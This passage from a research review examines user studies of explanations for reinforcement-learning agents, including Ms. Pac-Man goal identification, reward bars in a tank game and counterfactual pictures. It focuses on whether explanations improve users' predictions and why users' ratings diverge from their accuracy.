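Participants predicted significantly better with decision-path explanations than with sampled-behaviour explanations, templates or no explanation. The researchers report these differences as odds ratios, which compare the odds of a correct prediction under two conditions. The odds are the number of correct predictions divided by the number of wrong ones. If 40% of predictions are correct under one condition, the odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. An odds ratio of 4 would raise the share of correct predictions to 73%, and an odds ratio of 14 would raise it to 90%.

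The paper gives three odds ratios, but its main text and its appendix attach them to different comparisons:

| Odds ratio in favour of the decision path | Compared with, in the main text | Compared with, in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| 14.15 | Sampled behaviour | No explanation |
| 18.14 | Template | Sampled behaviour |
| 4.01 | No explanation | Template |

In both the main text and the appendix, people predicted best with decision-path explanations, but the results for the other explanations differ. According to the main text, people predicted much worse with sampled-behaviour explanations or templates than with no explanation. Templates helped considerably according to the appendix, and sampled-behaviour explanations made little difference.

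The appendix is probably right. The researchers had about four times as many predictions without an explanation as with any one type of explanation, and more data usually gives a more precise estimate. The appendix assigns the most precise of the three estimates, 14.15, to the comparison with no explanation.

In both versions, the odds of a correct prediction were at least 14 times higher with decision-path explanations than with sampled-behaviour ones. The instructions may have widened this gap, because they told participants to predict the next action "based on the explanation provided", which gave people a reason to follow explanations they doubted. A rescue coordinator who is free to ignore a doubtful explanation might make fewer wrong predictions because of it.

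Everyone made their first prediction without an explanation, so extra time to think could account for some of the improvement. But some people may have stuck to their first answer, which would make explanations look less helpful than they were. The fixed order affects only the comparison between having an explanation and having none, because all four types of explanation came second.

### Preferences that didn't follow the predictions

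The preferences matched the predictions in only one of the three comparisons. The effect size r in this table runs from −1 to 1. It is positive if people preferred the decision-path explanation and close to 0 if they had no consistent preference.

| Decision path compared with | Which helped people predict? | Which did people prefer? |
|---|---|---|
| Template | Decision path | Decision path (r = 0.71) |
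| Sampled behaviour | Decision path, by a wide margin | Neither (r = 0.06) |
| Expert | No detectable difference | Expert (r = −0.41) |

The most striking result is in the second row, where participants predicted far better with decision-path explanations. Yet they did not significantly prefer these to sampled-behaviour explanations in 81 comparisons, even though the animation had shown them what the agent did next.

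Interviews after the study suggest one reason. Some participants recognised that a sampled-behaviour explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy, but still liked it as much as the other explanation or more. They argued that it could be valid for an agent with a different policy. Suppose the engineer's step east is explained as a move to clear the rubble in room (2, 1), but the engineer then walks past that rubble. The explanation is false for the coordinator, who needs to know what this engineer is doing, but a generous reader might accept it because an engineer on Rescue would have stepped east for that reason.

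The third row is weaker evidence of a mismatch. Participants preferred the expert's explanations, and the researchers found no significant difference in prediction (p = 0.455). But the test uses only the 16 pairs in which a participant predicted correctly with one explanation and wrongly with the other. The p-value corresponds to a split of 10 to 6. For a significant result at the usual threshold, the same kind of explanation would have had to lead to the correct prediction in at least 13 of the 16. If one kind did so in 70% of such pairs, a study with 16 of them would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. The expert's explanations may therefore have been better for prediction, as participants' preferences would suggest, or worse.

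Preferences also changed between the group's studies. In November 2023, participants preferred decision-path explanations to sampled-behaviour ones and did not prefer the expert's. Both results were different in 2025, though participants still preferred decision-path explanations to templates. The changes are not very surprising, since the participants were different people and the display may have changed. Still, anyone who chose explanations using only the 2023 preferences would have had to reconsider two of the three choices.

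The 2025 study has other limits. The prediction and comparison tasks used separate cases, so it can't show whether people liked the very explanations that had misled them. The researchers measured preference with a single question to avoid tiring participants. Age and English proficiency affected some results, but the researchers drew no firm conclusions because most participants were students. Other people might find the grid harder or read the texts less carefully, which could change the size of every effect. The sample is less likely to explain the mismatch, since the same participants made the predictions and expressed the preferences.

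### Errors that readers missed

Participants in both tasks marked statements they thought were false or illogical. Zhang and colleagues found that participants were not significantly more likely to mark an explanation that contained a hallucination (odds ratio 1.62, p = 0.61), and concluded that people cannot reliably detect hallucinations.

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.26 to 10, so the study can't rule out that people were quite good at spotting errors, or that they were worse than chance. It does show that nobody should count on users to catch errors. Participants also marked errors in template explanations, which contained no hallucinations.

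Real hallucinations had no significant effect on predictions, perhaps because many of them concerned details that didn't matter for the next move. But in the comparison between decision-path and expert explanations, the odds of a correct prediction were only 0.18 times as high when the participant had marked an error, real or not. The expert's explanations contained no hallucinations, so some of these participants may have rejected a correct explanation and then predicted wrongly.

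Errors had little consistent effect on preferences either. A real hallucination made people like a decision-path explanation less when the alternative was a template (p = 0.037), but not when the alternative came from sampled behaviour or the expert. Unexpectedly, people who marked an error in the template also liked the decision-path explanation less. The marks may partly reflect a general dissatisfaction with both texts.

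### Four explanations of Ms. Pac-Man

Zhang and colleagues compared different texts about the same moves. Towers and colleagues compared more varied types of explanation, using the Ms. Pac-Man agents with four different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life. They recruited 100 English speakers online and gave each of them 16 goal-identification questions, four for each type of explanation:

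- **Similar-situation video.** A clip shows how the agent acted in an earlier situation that resembles the current one. As Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents’ Decision-Making*, describes, a program finds similar situations by comparing activity inside the agent's network across 40,000 recorded screens.
- **Expected-reward chart.** A bar chart shows how much reward the agent expects at each of its next 40 steps, and a language model summarises the pattern in a sentence.
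- **Next-action text.** A sentence names the move the agent is about to make.
- **Saliency map.** Colours on a picture of the game show which parts of the screen most influence the agent's next action.

The researchers showed each of 20 screens with explanations of all four agents. Any of the four could be the right answer for a given screen, so the screen alone couldn't reveal the goal, and guessing would be right 25% of the time.

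Participants identified the goal correctly 53.0% of the time with the video, 34.9% with the chart, 28.7% with the next-action text and 22.5% with the saliency map. With the video, 44 people got at least three of their four questions right, compared with fewer than ten for each of the other types. Accuracy with the video varied by agent. It was 69% for the agent that ate energy pills and ghosts and 41% for the one that ate dots.

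The next-action text did poorly partly because it did not always distinguish between agents. For nine of the 20 screens, Towers found that agents with different goals had the same best action, so the text for those agents was the same. Even a perfect reader would have had to guess between them, just as "the engineer is going east" fits both Search and Rescue.

The saliency map misled people more systematically. For all four goals, the most common answer was wrong. When the agent was trying to lose a life, for example, 37 answers gave its goal as eating dots and only 16 were correct. Towers suggests that the parts of the screen that matter for a given goal differ between people and neural networks. If a map highlights a row of dots, a person naturally concludes that the agent wants to eat them.

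### How often confident users were right

After each answer, participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale from "Very Unconfident" to "Very Confident". Confidence is well calibrated when people are right about as often as they expect to be, so someone who is 80% sure of each of ten answers should get about eight right. A scale in words doesn't give exact percentages, but the published figures show how often confident people were right.

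With the video, people gave 213 confident answers, of which 55.9% were right, and 58 very confident ones, of which 60.3% were right. Together that makes 154 correct answers out of 271, or 57%. The same calculation for the other types gives:

| Explanation | Right when confident or very confident | Right when unconfident or very unconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Similar-situation video | 57% of 271 answers | 38% of 37 answers |
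| Expected-reward chart | 37% of 180 answers | 35% of 88 answers |
| Next-action text | 28% of 220 answers | 33% of 51 answers |
| Saliency map | 24% of 188 answers | 18% of 97 answers |

Users were overconfident with the next-action text. They were confident in more than half of their answers, but those answers were right barely more often than random guesses among the four options.

Users' confidence was a useful sign of accuracy only with the video, where confident answers were right 19 percentage points more often than unconfident ones. With the chart, confident and unconfident answers were right almost equally often. Towers and colleagues report that accuracy fell as confidence rose with the next-action text, but this trend depends on small groups at the two ends of the confidence scale. Accuracy stayed between 28.6% and 29.7% in the three middle categories, which suggests that confidence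 with this text was little or no guide to accuracy.

Participants' average confidence was also only weakly correlated with their accuracy over all 16 questions (0.16). Several people with low confidence did well, so low confidence isn't a reliable sign that an explanation has failed.

### The chart that people disliked

After the four questions for each type, participants rated their overall confidence, how easy it was to identify the goal, and how well the explanation had helped them understand it. The average ratings, from 1 to 5, put the four types in a different order from accuracy:

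| Explanation | Goal identified correctly | Confidence | Ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar-situation video | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Expected-reward chart | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next-action text | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

The chart came second for accuracy but last in all three ratings. One participant "hadn't got a clue how to read the charts", although another thought the charts gave a better view into the agent's "mind". People who felt the chart had helped them understand the goal mostly or completely were right 32% of the time, compared with 42% of those who felt it had helped very little or not at all. That difference could be due to chance, but it provides no evidence that people knew whether they had understood.

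However, the chart came second only because of one agent, which was trying to lose a life and which participants could recognise by its minus signs. They identified its goal about half of the time. For the other three agents, they were right about 30% of the time with either the chart or the next-action text. Someone who looked only for minus signs, and otherwise guessed among the three remaining goals, would have scored 50% overall. The participants scored 35%, so many of them missed even this clue. Their complaints about the chart therefore had some basis.

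The next-action text is better evidence against relying on ratings. Its average rating for understanding was almost the same as the video's (3.50 against 3.56), but participants identified the goal almost twice as often with the video. They could easily understand a sentence such as "the agent wants to move up", and may have mistaken that for understanding the agent's goal.

### What the comparison leaves open

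Towers and colleagues suggest improvements to their study, in which some participants were confused by the task or the explanations. Four questions per type gave little data on each person, and the survey had no attention checks to identify people who were clicking through it. Most participants spent between three and six minutes on all 16 questions, and Towers suspects that some answered at random. Random answers would pull accuracy towards 25% for every type and weaken any relationship between confidence and accuracy, but they can't explain why the same people did so much better with the video.

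A bigger problem is that the explanations differed in both medium and content. The video showed a stretch of behaviour, while the text named one action. The video may have worked better because people find moving pictures easier to follow, because it showed more of what the agent does over time, or both. Researchers could separate these effects by describing the video's events in text, or by showing the single next action as a short clip. Until someone does this, the result is not a reason to replace text with video, though it does suggest that people need to see more than one action to recognise a goal.

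The video is also hardly an explanation like Zhang and colleagues' texts, because it only shows the agent in a similar situation and leaves users to work out the reason for its behaviour. That may be better than giving them a wrong reason, but the video can still mislead them if the agent would act differently in the current situation.

### Better results with labelled rewards

Towers and colleagues write that two earlier studies also found poor performance despite high confidence. Those studies were more encouraging than this suggests.

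Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked people to work out the priorities of agents in a driving simulation and in Ms. Pac-Man. One driving agent, for instance, earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping to the right-hand lane. The agents learned a separate forecast for each source of reward and chose the action with the highest total:

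Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … 

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s, and each term on the right is the part of that reward that comes from one source. Some participants saw these parts as labelled bars, others saw situations where the agent's choice mattered most, and some saw both. In the driving study, the researchers measured how much a choice mattered by the gap between the Q-values of the best and worst actions.

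The bars helped people identify the agents' priorities in both studies, and the selected situations also helped in Ms. Pac-Man. When two agents' priorities differed only slightly, people did better with both the bars and the situations than with either alone. The labels probably explain much of the difference from Towers and colleagues' chart. Users can almost read the agent's priority off a tall bar marked "change lane", while the chart showed when the agent expected rewards and left users to work out what the rewards were for. The bars are also faithful in an important respect, because the agent chooses its action by adding up the same numbers.

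In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber and colleagues altered pictures of Ms. Pac-Man just enough to make the agent choose a different action. If removing a ghost makes the agent go straight to a pill instead of taking a detour, for example, the agent was probably avoiding the ghost. The altered pictures helped participants recognise agents' strategies, but didn't help them choose the right agent for a particular task, such as surviving or scoring points. Participants also weren't satisfied with the pictures. Anyone who had relied on satisfaction alone might have discarded them, even though they helped people recognise strategies.

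### Keeping an answer after reading what is wrong with it

Users might do better if an explanation pointed out its own weaknesses. In *Generating Impact and Critique Explanations of Predictions made by a Goal Recognizer*, da Silva Ferreira, Zukerman and colleagues (2025) tested this with a program that observes agents and estimates which goal they are pursuing. Participants had to work out which of six missions a team of three planetary rovers was on. They rated the likelihood of each mission from 1 to 7, then rated it again after seeing the program's prediction and once more after reading an explanation.

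A basic explanation listed the most likely missions and the observations that had most influenced the prediction. A critique added any evidence against the prediction. In one example, the program rated missions 2 and 6 most likely, but a rover that collects only soil had just driven towards places where neither mission needed soil collected. The critique included this evidence and the fact that everything the rovers had done so far fitted missions 1 and 4.

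The researchers analysed 141 valid surveys. When the program was right, critiques made people more confident in the correct missions. Among those who read both types of explanation, the average likelihood rating for the correct missions rose from 5.43 to 5.80. When the program was wrong, it rose only from 4.61 to 4.79, a change that was not significant. Critiques also didn't significantly lower the likelihood ratings for the wrong missions. People largely kept the program's answer even after reading the evidence against it.

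People who saw both types didn't act on the critiques' warning, yet they rated critiques higher on five of six measures, including helpfulness in judging when to trust the program. Ratings of the two types were closer among people who saw only one, so the preference appeared mainly when people could compare them directly. da Silva Ferreira and colleagues note that people generally prefer longer explanations, and critiques of wrong predictions were much longer.

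The researchers suggest that the critiques may have been too mild, or that the paid online participants may not have cared enough about imaginary rovers to change their answers. They are following up with a small group of more engaged participants. The program explained its guess about other agents' goals rather than its own actions, but its users faced the same problem as a coordinator who reads a confident account of the engineer's plans and then sees something that doesn't fit it.

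### What would make ratings informative

A rating is informative about understanding if people who give a high rating are more likely to predict correctly than people who give a low one. Researchers can measure this by collecting both from the same person about the same explanation:

P(correct | high rating) − P(correct | low rating)

In Towers and colleagues' study, this difference for confidence was 19 percentage points with the video, between 1 and 2 with the chart, 6 with the saliency map and about −6 with the next-action text. If the difference is large and holds up with new users and new agents, ratings could replace some of the more expensive prediction tests. But it varied so much between types of explanation that researchers would have to establish it separately for each.

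Researchers need to be able to match people's trust ratings to their predictions. *ReShap* (2026) describes a study in which 50 people use a decision tree to work out what it will do in Ms. Pac-Man, but they rate their trust in it only once, after all four trials. If someone got two right and two wrong, researchers can't tell whether that person trusted the tree more when they were right. A rating after each trial would show this and take only a few seconds more.

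Confidence would be easier to check if people gave it as a percentage. Researchers can score each answer by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so that lower scores are better. If two people each get three out of ten predictions right, one who was 90% sure every time scores 0.57 on average, while one who was 30% sure every time scores 0.21. Participants who want a good score therefore have no reason to overstate their confidence.

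If users gave their confidence as a percentage, researchers could also detect explanations that improve accuracy slightly but make users much too confident. For example, an explanation might raise accuracy from 40% to 45% and average confidence from 40% to 70%. Satisfaction ratings might rise too, and a researcher who measured only accuracy and satisfaction would then call the explanation a success.

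Another check is to include explanations known to be useless. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) compared explanations that users could act on with "placebic" ones, which look like explanations but contain no useful information. Users found both kinds equally satisfying, but those who received the useful explanations did significantly better on tests of what they had learned. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) reports a similar result. Useful explanations improved users' performance, but survey responses did not differ significantly, even between explanations and no explanation.

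For the search-and-rescue agents, researchers could mix in false explanations that give the rubble as the reason when the engineer is on Search, and empty ones such as "The engineer is going east because that is the best move." If participants rate these as highly as the accurate explanations, their ratings can still show which texts are easy to read, but not which ones help people understand the engineer.

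## Whether users with explanations predict better than users without

People learn a good deal about an agent by watching it, so an explanation can outperform several others and still add nothing to what users learn from watching. Only a few experiments include a group that sees the same agent without an explanation. Compared with that group, the results for users with explanations range from large gains to lower scores in some situations.

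### A tank with four targets

In autumn 2018, 124 people with no training in AI spent two hours each in a laboratory at Oregon State University, trying to work out how an agent played a simple strategy game. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues first described the experiment in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) and published a fuller account in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

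The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quarters, which contain objects such as enemy forts and friendly cities. On each turn it must attack one of them. It gains points when enemies suffer damage and loses points when friends do.

Everyone saw the same 14 turns. On each turn, participants first clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack, so a random guess would usually be right about 25% of the time. They then saw what the agent did, together with the explanation for their group:

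- **Saliency maps.** Bright colours mark the objects that most affect the agent's forecasts of reward. To find them, a program changes one property of an object, such as its size or whether it is an enemy, and measures how much the forecast changes.
- **Reward bars.** For each possible attack, six bars show how much reward of each type the agent expects, for example from damaging an enemy fort. The agent chooses the attack with the highest total, like the agents in Septon and colleagues' studies.
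- **Both** of these.
- **Neither.**

Each group had about 31 people. The explanation came after the prediction, so it could help only with later turns.

After the last turn, participants described the agent's method in their own words. The researchers gave up to 25 points for each of four ideas: that the agent acts consistently, that it tries to maximise its score, that it attacks enemies rather than friends, and that it prefers large, healthy targets. They also gave small bonuses for finer points and took off a little for mistakes. Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with neither (p = 0.005). The published statistics imply a gap of about 23 points, where 100 meant a description contained all four ideas.

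The reward bars may account for most of the improvement. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen the bars scored significantly higher than people who had not (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

The reward bars also exposed a flaw in the agent. During training it had sometimes attacked targets at random, including its own side, and had learned to expect the resulting penalties. It still expected them after the random attacks had stopped. Only eight people noticed this, and all eight had seen the bars. Saliency maps seemed to help people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was close to destruction. Of the 15 people who noticed this, 10 had seen the maps.

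### Better descriptions without better predictions

The group with both explanations described the agent best, but it did not consistently predict the agent's attacks better than the other groups. No group improved noticeably over the 14 turns, and the most accurate group changed from one turn to the next.

Reward bars helped most when the agent did something that seemed unreasonable. On turn 4, an enemy tank was attacking a friendly city, and many people expected the agent to defend the city. It attacked something else, because none of its six types of reward came from destroying tanks. Of the 19 people who predicted this correctly, 13 had seen the bars.

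On turns 6, 9 and 11, however, the group with both explanations made the fewest correct predictions and the group with neither made the most. On turn 6, one person without explanations correctly chose a target because it had "the lowest health of all of the enemy objects". Someone with both explanations tried to account for the agent's own health, which objects were friends and how healthy the enemies were, and chose the wrong target.

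These three turns are weaker evidence of harm than they seem. If explanations made no difference, each of the four groups would still come last on three or four of the 14 turns by chance. The group without explanations would be less likely to come first on all three of those turns (about 1 in 27, if the order of the other groups is random), but the researchers picked out the turns after seeing the results. It is safer to conclude that the explanations that clearly improved people's descriptions of the agent had no consistent effect on their predictions. Anderson and colleagues write that it remains unclear whether the reward bars helped people predict.

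Another early experiment had a more positive result. Anderson and colleagues report that Madumal and colleagues' explanations of a StarCraft II agent led to significantly better predictions than the alternatives. Madumal and colleagues' participants chose from a short list of actions, while those in the tank game could click on any object on the map.

### Mental load

Mental load is the effort a task demands of a person. Some of it comes from the problem itself and some from learning what an explanation contains. The rest is wasted, for example on searching a crowded screen for the part that matters. Searching leaves people less effort for working out what the agent will do, so they can predict less accurately with an explanation than without one, even when it contains useful information.

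Anderson and colleagues measured mental load with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire in which people rate aspects of a task such as mental demand, time pressure and frustration after finishing it. People who saw reward bars reported significantly more mental demand than people who saw only saliency maps, by about half a standard deviation.

To find out whether two explanations cost more than the sum of their parts, the researchers calculated how much time pressure the combined group should have felt:

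expected pressure = S + R − N

Here S is the average rating in the group with saliency maps, R the average in the group with reward bars, and N the average in the group with neither. Subtracting N avoids counting the pressure of the game itself twice. The combined group reported significantly more time pressure than S + R − N. It also ran out of time more often, with 17 missed deadlines compared with 10 in the other three groups together, as Anderson and colleagues had noted in their first account.

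The display shows why. The combined group saw 24 bars, one for each pairing of four possible attacks with six types of reward, and each bar had its own five saliency maps, for a total of 120 maps. The saliency group saw only the five maps for the chosen attack. Because the combined group received far more material than the other two groups put together, the experiment can't separate the effect of combining two explanations from the effect of quantity.

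The reward bars may also have drawn attention away from the game. When explaining their predictions, participants who saw only the bars mentioned the current situation on the map significantly less often than any other group. Many of them tried to guess what the next set of bars would look like and predicted the attack from that.

Nobody has confirmed that mental load caused the poor predictions on turns 6, 9 and 11. Testing this would require giving people the same explanations with more time, or with fewer maps on screen at once. But participants already had eight minutes for most turns, far longer than a rescue coordinator would have while her robots were moving. Anderson and colleagues suggest letting people ask for an explanation when they want one. On four of the 14 turns, at least three quarters of the people without explanations predicted correctly, so most of them did not need the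 24 bars to predict those turns.

### Text about what attracts and deters the agent

Reward bars leave users to combine the numbers. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, whose journal version appeared in 2025, describes a way to put similar information into a sentence. Alongside the agent, the researchers train a separate model for each source of reward, such as a goal or a dangerous object. Each model learns how strongly its source affects a given action in a given state:

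U(s, a) = |r| + γ max U(s′, a′)

Here r is the agent's reward from this source on its current move, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. As before, γ makes later rewards count for less. The formula omits the sign of the reward because the model measures only how strongly the source influences the agent, not whether it attracts or deters the agent.

When a user asks why the agent went up instead of down, a program simulates both routes, averages each model's values along each one, and puts the largest difference between the routes into a template. The answer might be that the route down passes close to dangerous blue obstacles and that going up is safer. The models only approximate the agent. When the researchers used them together to choose actions in a small maze, they matched the agent's choice 72% of the time.

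The researchers tested the text in that maze with 81 people in four groups. Participants predicted three times whether the agent would go up or down on its way to a green square. The first prediction was a trick, because the program decided which objects were dangerous only after people had answered, and made sure they were wrong. After that the dangerous objects stayed the same. Participants saw the agent's actual choice each time, and three groups also received an explanation. The shares who got both remaining predictions right were:

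| Explanation | Both predictions right |
|---|---|
| Text about sources of reward | 86% of 21 people |
| Average expected reward of each route | 67% of 21 people |
| Map of expected rewards | 63% of 19 people |
| None | 55% of 20 people |

The text was significantly better than no explanation, but that difference would no longer have been significant if one more person in the text group had made a mistake. Its lead over the other explanations could have been due to chance.

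The second experiment used a harder game and gave a clearer result. In a game much like Minecraft, an agent called Jade had to collect materials and build tools to reach a diamond. The researchers replaced the game's pictures with unrelated ones so that participants could not rely on experience of similar games. The 96 participants saw Jade choose between two places to get wood, then predicted what it would do or avoid in another situation. Those who had read the text about sources of reward were right 72% of the time, compared with 34% of those with no explanation. A third group, which had read only the agent's numerical values for the two options, was right 28% of the time.

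The text group was also better at ranking the factors that influenced Jade. Its average error was 1.19, against 3.63 without an explanation and 3.09 with the numerical values.

Part of this gain probably came from reading the explanation rather than reasoning about the agent. The text listed what Jade would prioritise next, and the test asked about closely related choices. The researchers analysed participants' reasons and found that 43% of the answers in the text group relied on the explanation alone. They point out that the rest also drew on other ideas, so the text did not give everyone the answer. The disguised pictures also put people without explanations at an unusual disadvantage, because they could have guessed more for themselves if they had seen ordinary doors and staircases.

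The ratings from the two experiments were less clear-cut than the scores. In the maze, participants found the text significantly easier to understand than either of the other explanations. In Jade's world, where the text improved predictions most, the ratings differed significantly only on the amount of detail. One participant in the text group answered every question correctly but still complained that Jade's "motivation doesn't make sense to me".

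### A picture of what should have been there

Some users want to know why an agent failed so they can fix the problem. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) explains failures by showing how the agent's surroundings would have needed to differ for it to act as the user expected.

Like Wenninghoff's prototype, their agent has a learned model of its world. The model estimates P(s′ | s, a), the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. The researchers add a second model that estimates P(s | s′, a), the probability that the agent was in state s before action a led to s′. They train it on the same experience in reverse order.

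To produce an explanation, the system starts with the action the user wanted. The ordinary model predicts the state that would have followed, and the reverse model generates a picture of the state that would normally have come before that one. The user can compare this picture with the real scene. For example, if a warehouse robot ignores a pallet because it is the wrong colour, the picture might show a pallet of the right colour.

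The researchers tested this by asking 70 people to work out why agents in a simple game failed to make coffee. The recipes included lava, so common sense was of little use. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had tampered with the kitchen after training the agent. Everyone watched a video of the failure and saw four snapshots from it. The 37 people in the explanation group also saw a generated picture beside each snapshot. Participants then chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess would be right about 6% of the time.

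| What the researchers had done | Correct with generated pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe didn't need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved a necessary object | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked a necessary object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed a necessary object | 84% | 42% |
| All four scenarios | 65% | 27% |

Across all four scenarios, the odds of a correct answer were 5.12 times as high with the pictures. That calculation treats each person's four answers as if they came from four people, but the difference was also significant in each scenario separately.

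This study tested whether users could diagnose the agent's failure, not whether they could predict its next action. The task was close to a spot-the-difference puzzle, because the generated picture showed the missing or misplaced object where the agent had learned to find it. That is the right information for a user who wants to repair the kitchen, but Singh and colleagues did not test whether people could use it to get the agent working.

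The agents were also unusually easy to diagnose. The researchers had trained each one in a single unchanging kitchen so that any change would disrupt its behaviour, and one of the four snapshots always showed the moment the agent went wrong. A coordinator whose engineer has failed to reach a victim would have to find that moment herself, and the cause might be one of many small differences from the training site.

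The pictures significantly reduced mental load, and people who had them took about as long per scenario as people who didn't (3.55 minutes against 3.68). The contrast with the tank game makes sense, because people could compare each generated picture directly with the snapshot beside it, whereas they had to translate reward bars into a guess about the map.

Participants who were given the pictures were more satisfied with the error reports and reported more trust. The researchers had predicted that trust in the agent would rise, and they count the result as support. It would be reasonable for these participants to trust the error reports more. But they had just watched the agent fail four times, so if they trusted the agent itself more, the explanation had misled them about whether it would succeed.

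### Who does what in a team of agents

Someone coordinating several robots also needs to know how their work fits together. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) covers agents that each follow their own policy and see only nearby squares. The agents may finish their tasks in a different order each time, so an explanation has to distinguish what must happen from what may happen.

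The researchers developed a summary of the whole team and a way to answer specific questions about it. They tested both against explanations adapted from methods for single agents. Neither experiment had a group without explanations, so the results show which explanation worked better, but not whether either was better than just watching the robots.

In the first experiment, 20 people answered questions about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task always had to come before another. The new summary listed each robot's tasks and the rules about their order for the three most common plans. The older summary gave each robot a separate flowchart, so users had to work out where robots cooperated. Participants answered an average of 4.25 out of six questions correctly with the new summary and 3.1 with the flowcharts. The effect size was 0.96, so the average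 improvement was about as large as the typical variation in improvement between people.

Before rating each summary, participants learned how many questions they had answered correctly. Even so, they rated the new summary significantly higher on only one of seven qualities, completeness. Boggess and colleagues suggest that the flowcharts may have been rated more favourably because they looked familiar.

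In the second experiment, 21 people used explanations of when robots would do a task, why they hadn't done it, or what they would do next. Participants scored much higher with the new explanations on all three kinds of question (effect sizes of 2.16, 2.96 and 2.69). This time they also rated the new explanations significantly higher on all seven qualities.

These effects are very large, partly because of the questions participants were asked. In one example, participants read that after robot 2 checked the stairs, a victim would be rescued, an obstacle would be removed, and a fire might be fought. They then had to select every task that could follow, and all the answers were in the text. The older explanations left out tasks that were possible but not certain, so people who read them carefully and believed them would often give incomplete answers. The questions about why a robot had failed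 were slightly harder, because participants had to apply the explanation to a second map.

### When users answer or play for themselves

An explanation can also help people with their own task, and researchers sometimes treat this as evidence that the people understand the agent. In a large experiment of this kind, described in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) had 286 participants answer multiple-choice questions about imaginary people, with advice from a virtual agent. Seven groups received different types of explanation with the advice, including decision trees, similar past cases and the probability of each answer. An eighth group received advice alone.

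The type of explanation did not significantly affect how many questions people answered correctly, how often they followed the advice or how long they took. Explanations also did not help them reject bad advice, which made up five of the 14 suggestions in the main part of the experiment.

Ratings did differ on a questionnaire about how understandable and usable the explanations were. Descriptions of what would have changed the answer averaged 177 points out of 210, compared with 158 for no explanation and 145 for tables of probabilities. People who gave higher ratings tended to answer more questions correctly, but the correlation was very weak (0.15).

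This experiment measured how much users relied on advice and how accurate their own answers were. A user who knew the answer could reject bad advice without knowing how the adviser worked. The experiment could hardly have measured how well people predicted an agent, because the researchers wrote all the advice and explanations themselves and told participants that a different agent was advising them on each question. Participants therefore had no single agent whose habits they could learn.

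*State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) presents a system that connects an agent's moves with concepts people understand and describes them in sentences. The explanations significantly improved people's own play in Connect 4 and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft.

Playing better is worthwhile, but it doesn't show that a user understands the agent. Someone who reads that a Connect 4 agent moved to block three pieces in a row can adopt the same rule and win more games. They may still not know whether the agent would block or attack if it could do either. In the tank game, a good human player might well have saved the friendly city, and so would have predicted the agent's move wrongly.

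### What the successful experiments have in common

Most of these experiments measured different things, so their results can't be averaged into a single effect:

| Study | Compared with | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues, 124 people | No explanation | Description of the agent's method | Significantly better only with saliency maps and reward bars together |
| | No explanation | Next action | No consistent difference |
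| *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, 81 people | No explanation | Next direction, two predictions | Both right: 86% against 55% |
| The same, 96 people | No explanation | What the agent would do or avoid | 72% against 34% |
| Zhang and colleagues (2025), 29 people | Their own predictions before reading | Next action | Odds of a correct answer 4 or 14 times as high (the paper gives both) |
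| Singh and colleagues, 70 people | No explanation | Cause of the agent's failure | 65% against 27% |
| Boggess and colleagues, 20 people | Separate flowcharts | Tasks and order in a team | 4.25 against 3.1 out of 6 |
| The same, 21 people | Explanations adapted from single agents | When, why not and what next | Effect sizes from 2.16 to 2.96 |
| Towers and colleagues (2025), 100 people | Random guessing (25%) | The agent's goal | 22.5% to 53.0%, depending on the explanation |
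| Silva and colleagues, 286 people | No explanation | Users' own answers | No significant difference |

The largest gains came when the explanation contained what participants had to identify. The generated picture showed the missing object they had to name, and the explanation of the robot team listed the possible next tasks they had to select. In the tank game, by contrast, people had to use general information about earlier turns to predict a new one, and they mostly did not benefit.

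The gains still matter, because an explanation should answer the user's question. A coordinator who wants to know what could happen after a robot checks the stairs should get a list of the possible outcomes. But the gains are weak evidence that an explanation helps with questions it wasn't written to answer. Someone who learns from a picture that a cup has moved may be no better at predicting what the agent will do when the cup is back in place.

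In every experiment where explanations improved prediction, the agent acted in a simple world, and people usually chose from a handful of possible answers. Those conditions probably help, but they can't be enough, since the tank game was also simple and offered only four targets. These experiments also don't show how quickly the benefit would shrink in a larger world. Anderson and colleagues doubt that their display would work in a full strategy game, where an agent may have hundreds of decisions to explain at any moment.

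The samples are also small. In the maze experiment, which had about 20 people in each group, a gain over the group without explanations had to be around 30 percentage points to be statistically significant. Studies this small usually find a significant gain only when they happen to measure an unusually large one, so the gains they report are likely to be too high. The true benefit of the text about sources of reward may be well below the 31 points measured.

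Most of the clear gains also come from researchers who were testing their own methods. They chose the situations, the questions and the rival explanations, and each choice can favour a new method even when the researchers are honest. The experiments on Jade and on the coffee-making agents share four authors, so they are not fully independent evidence. Silva's team compared seven broad types of explanation rather than proposing a new one, and found no significant effect on users' own accuracy. But researchers with a stake in a method don't always get favourable results. Two members of Anderson's team had helped to develop reward bars as explanations, and the team still found no consistent benefit for predictions.

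## Whether the findings hold for language-model agents that describe their own work
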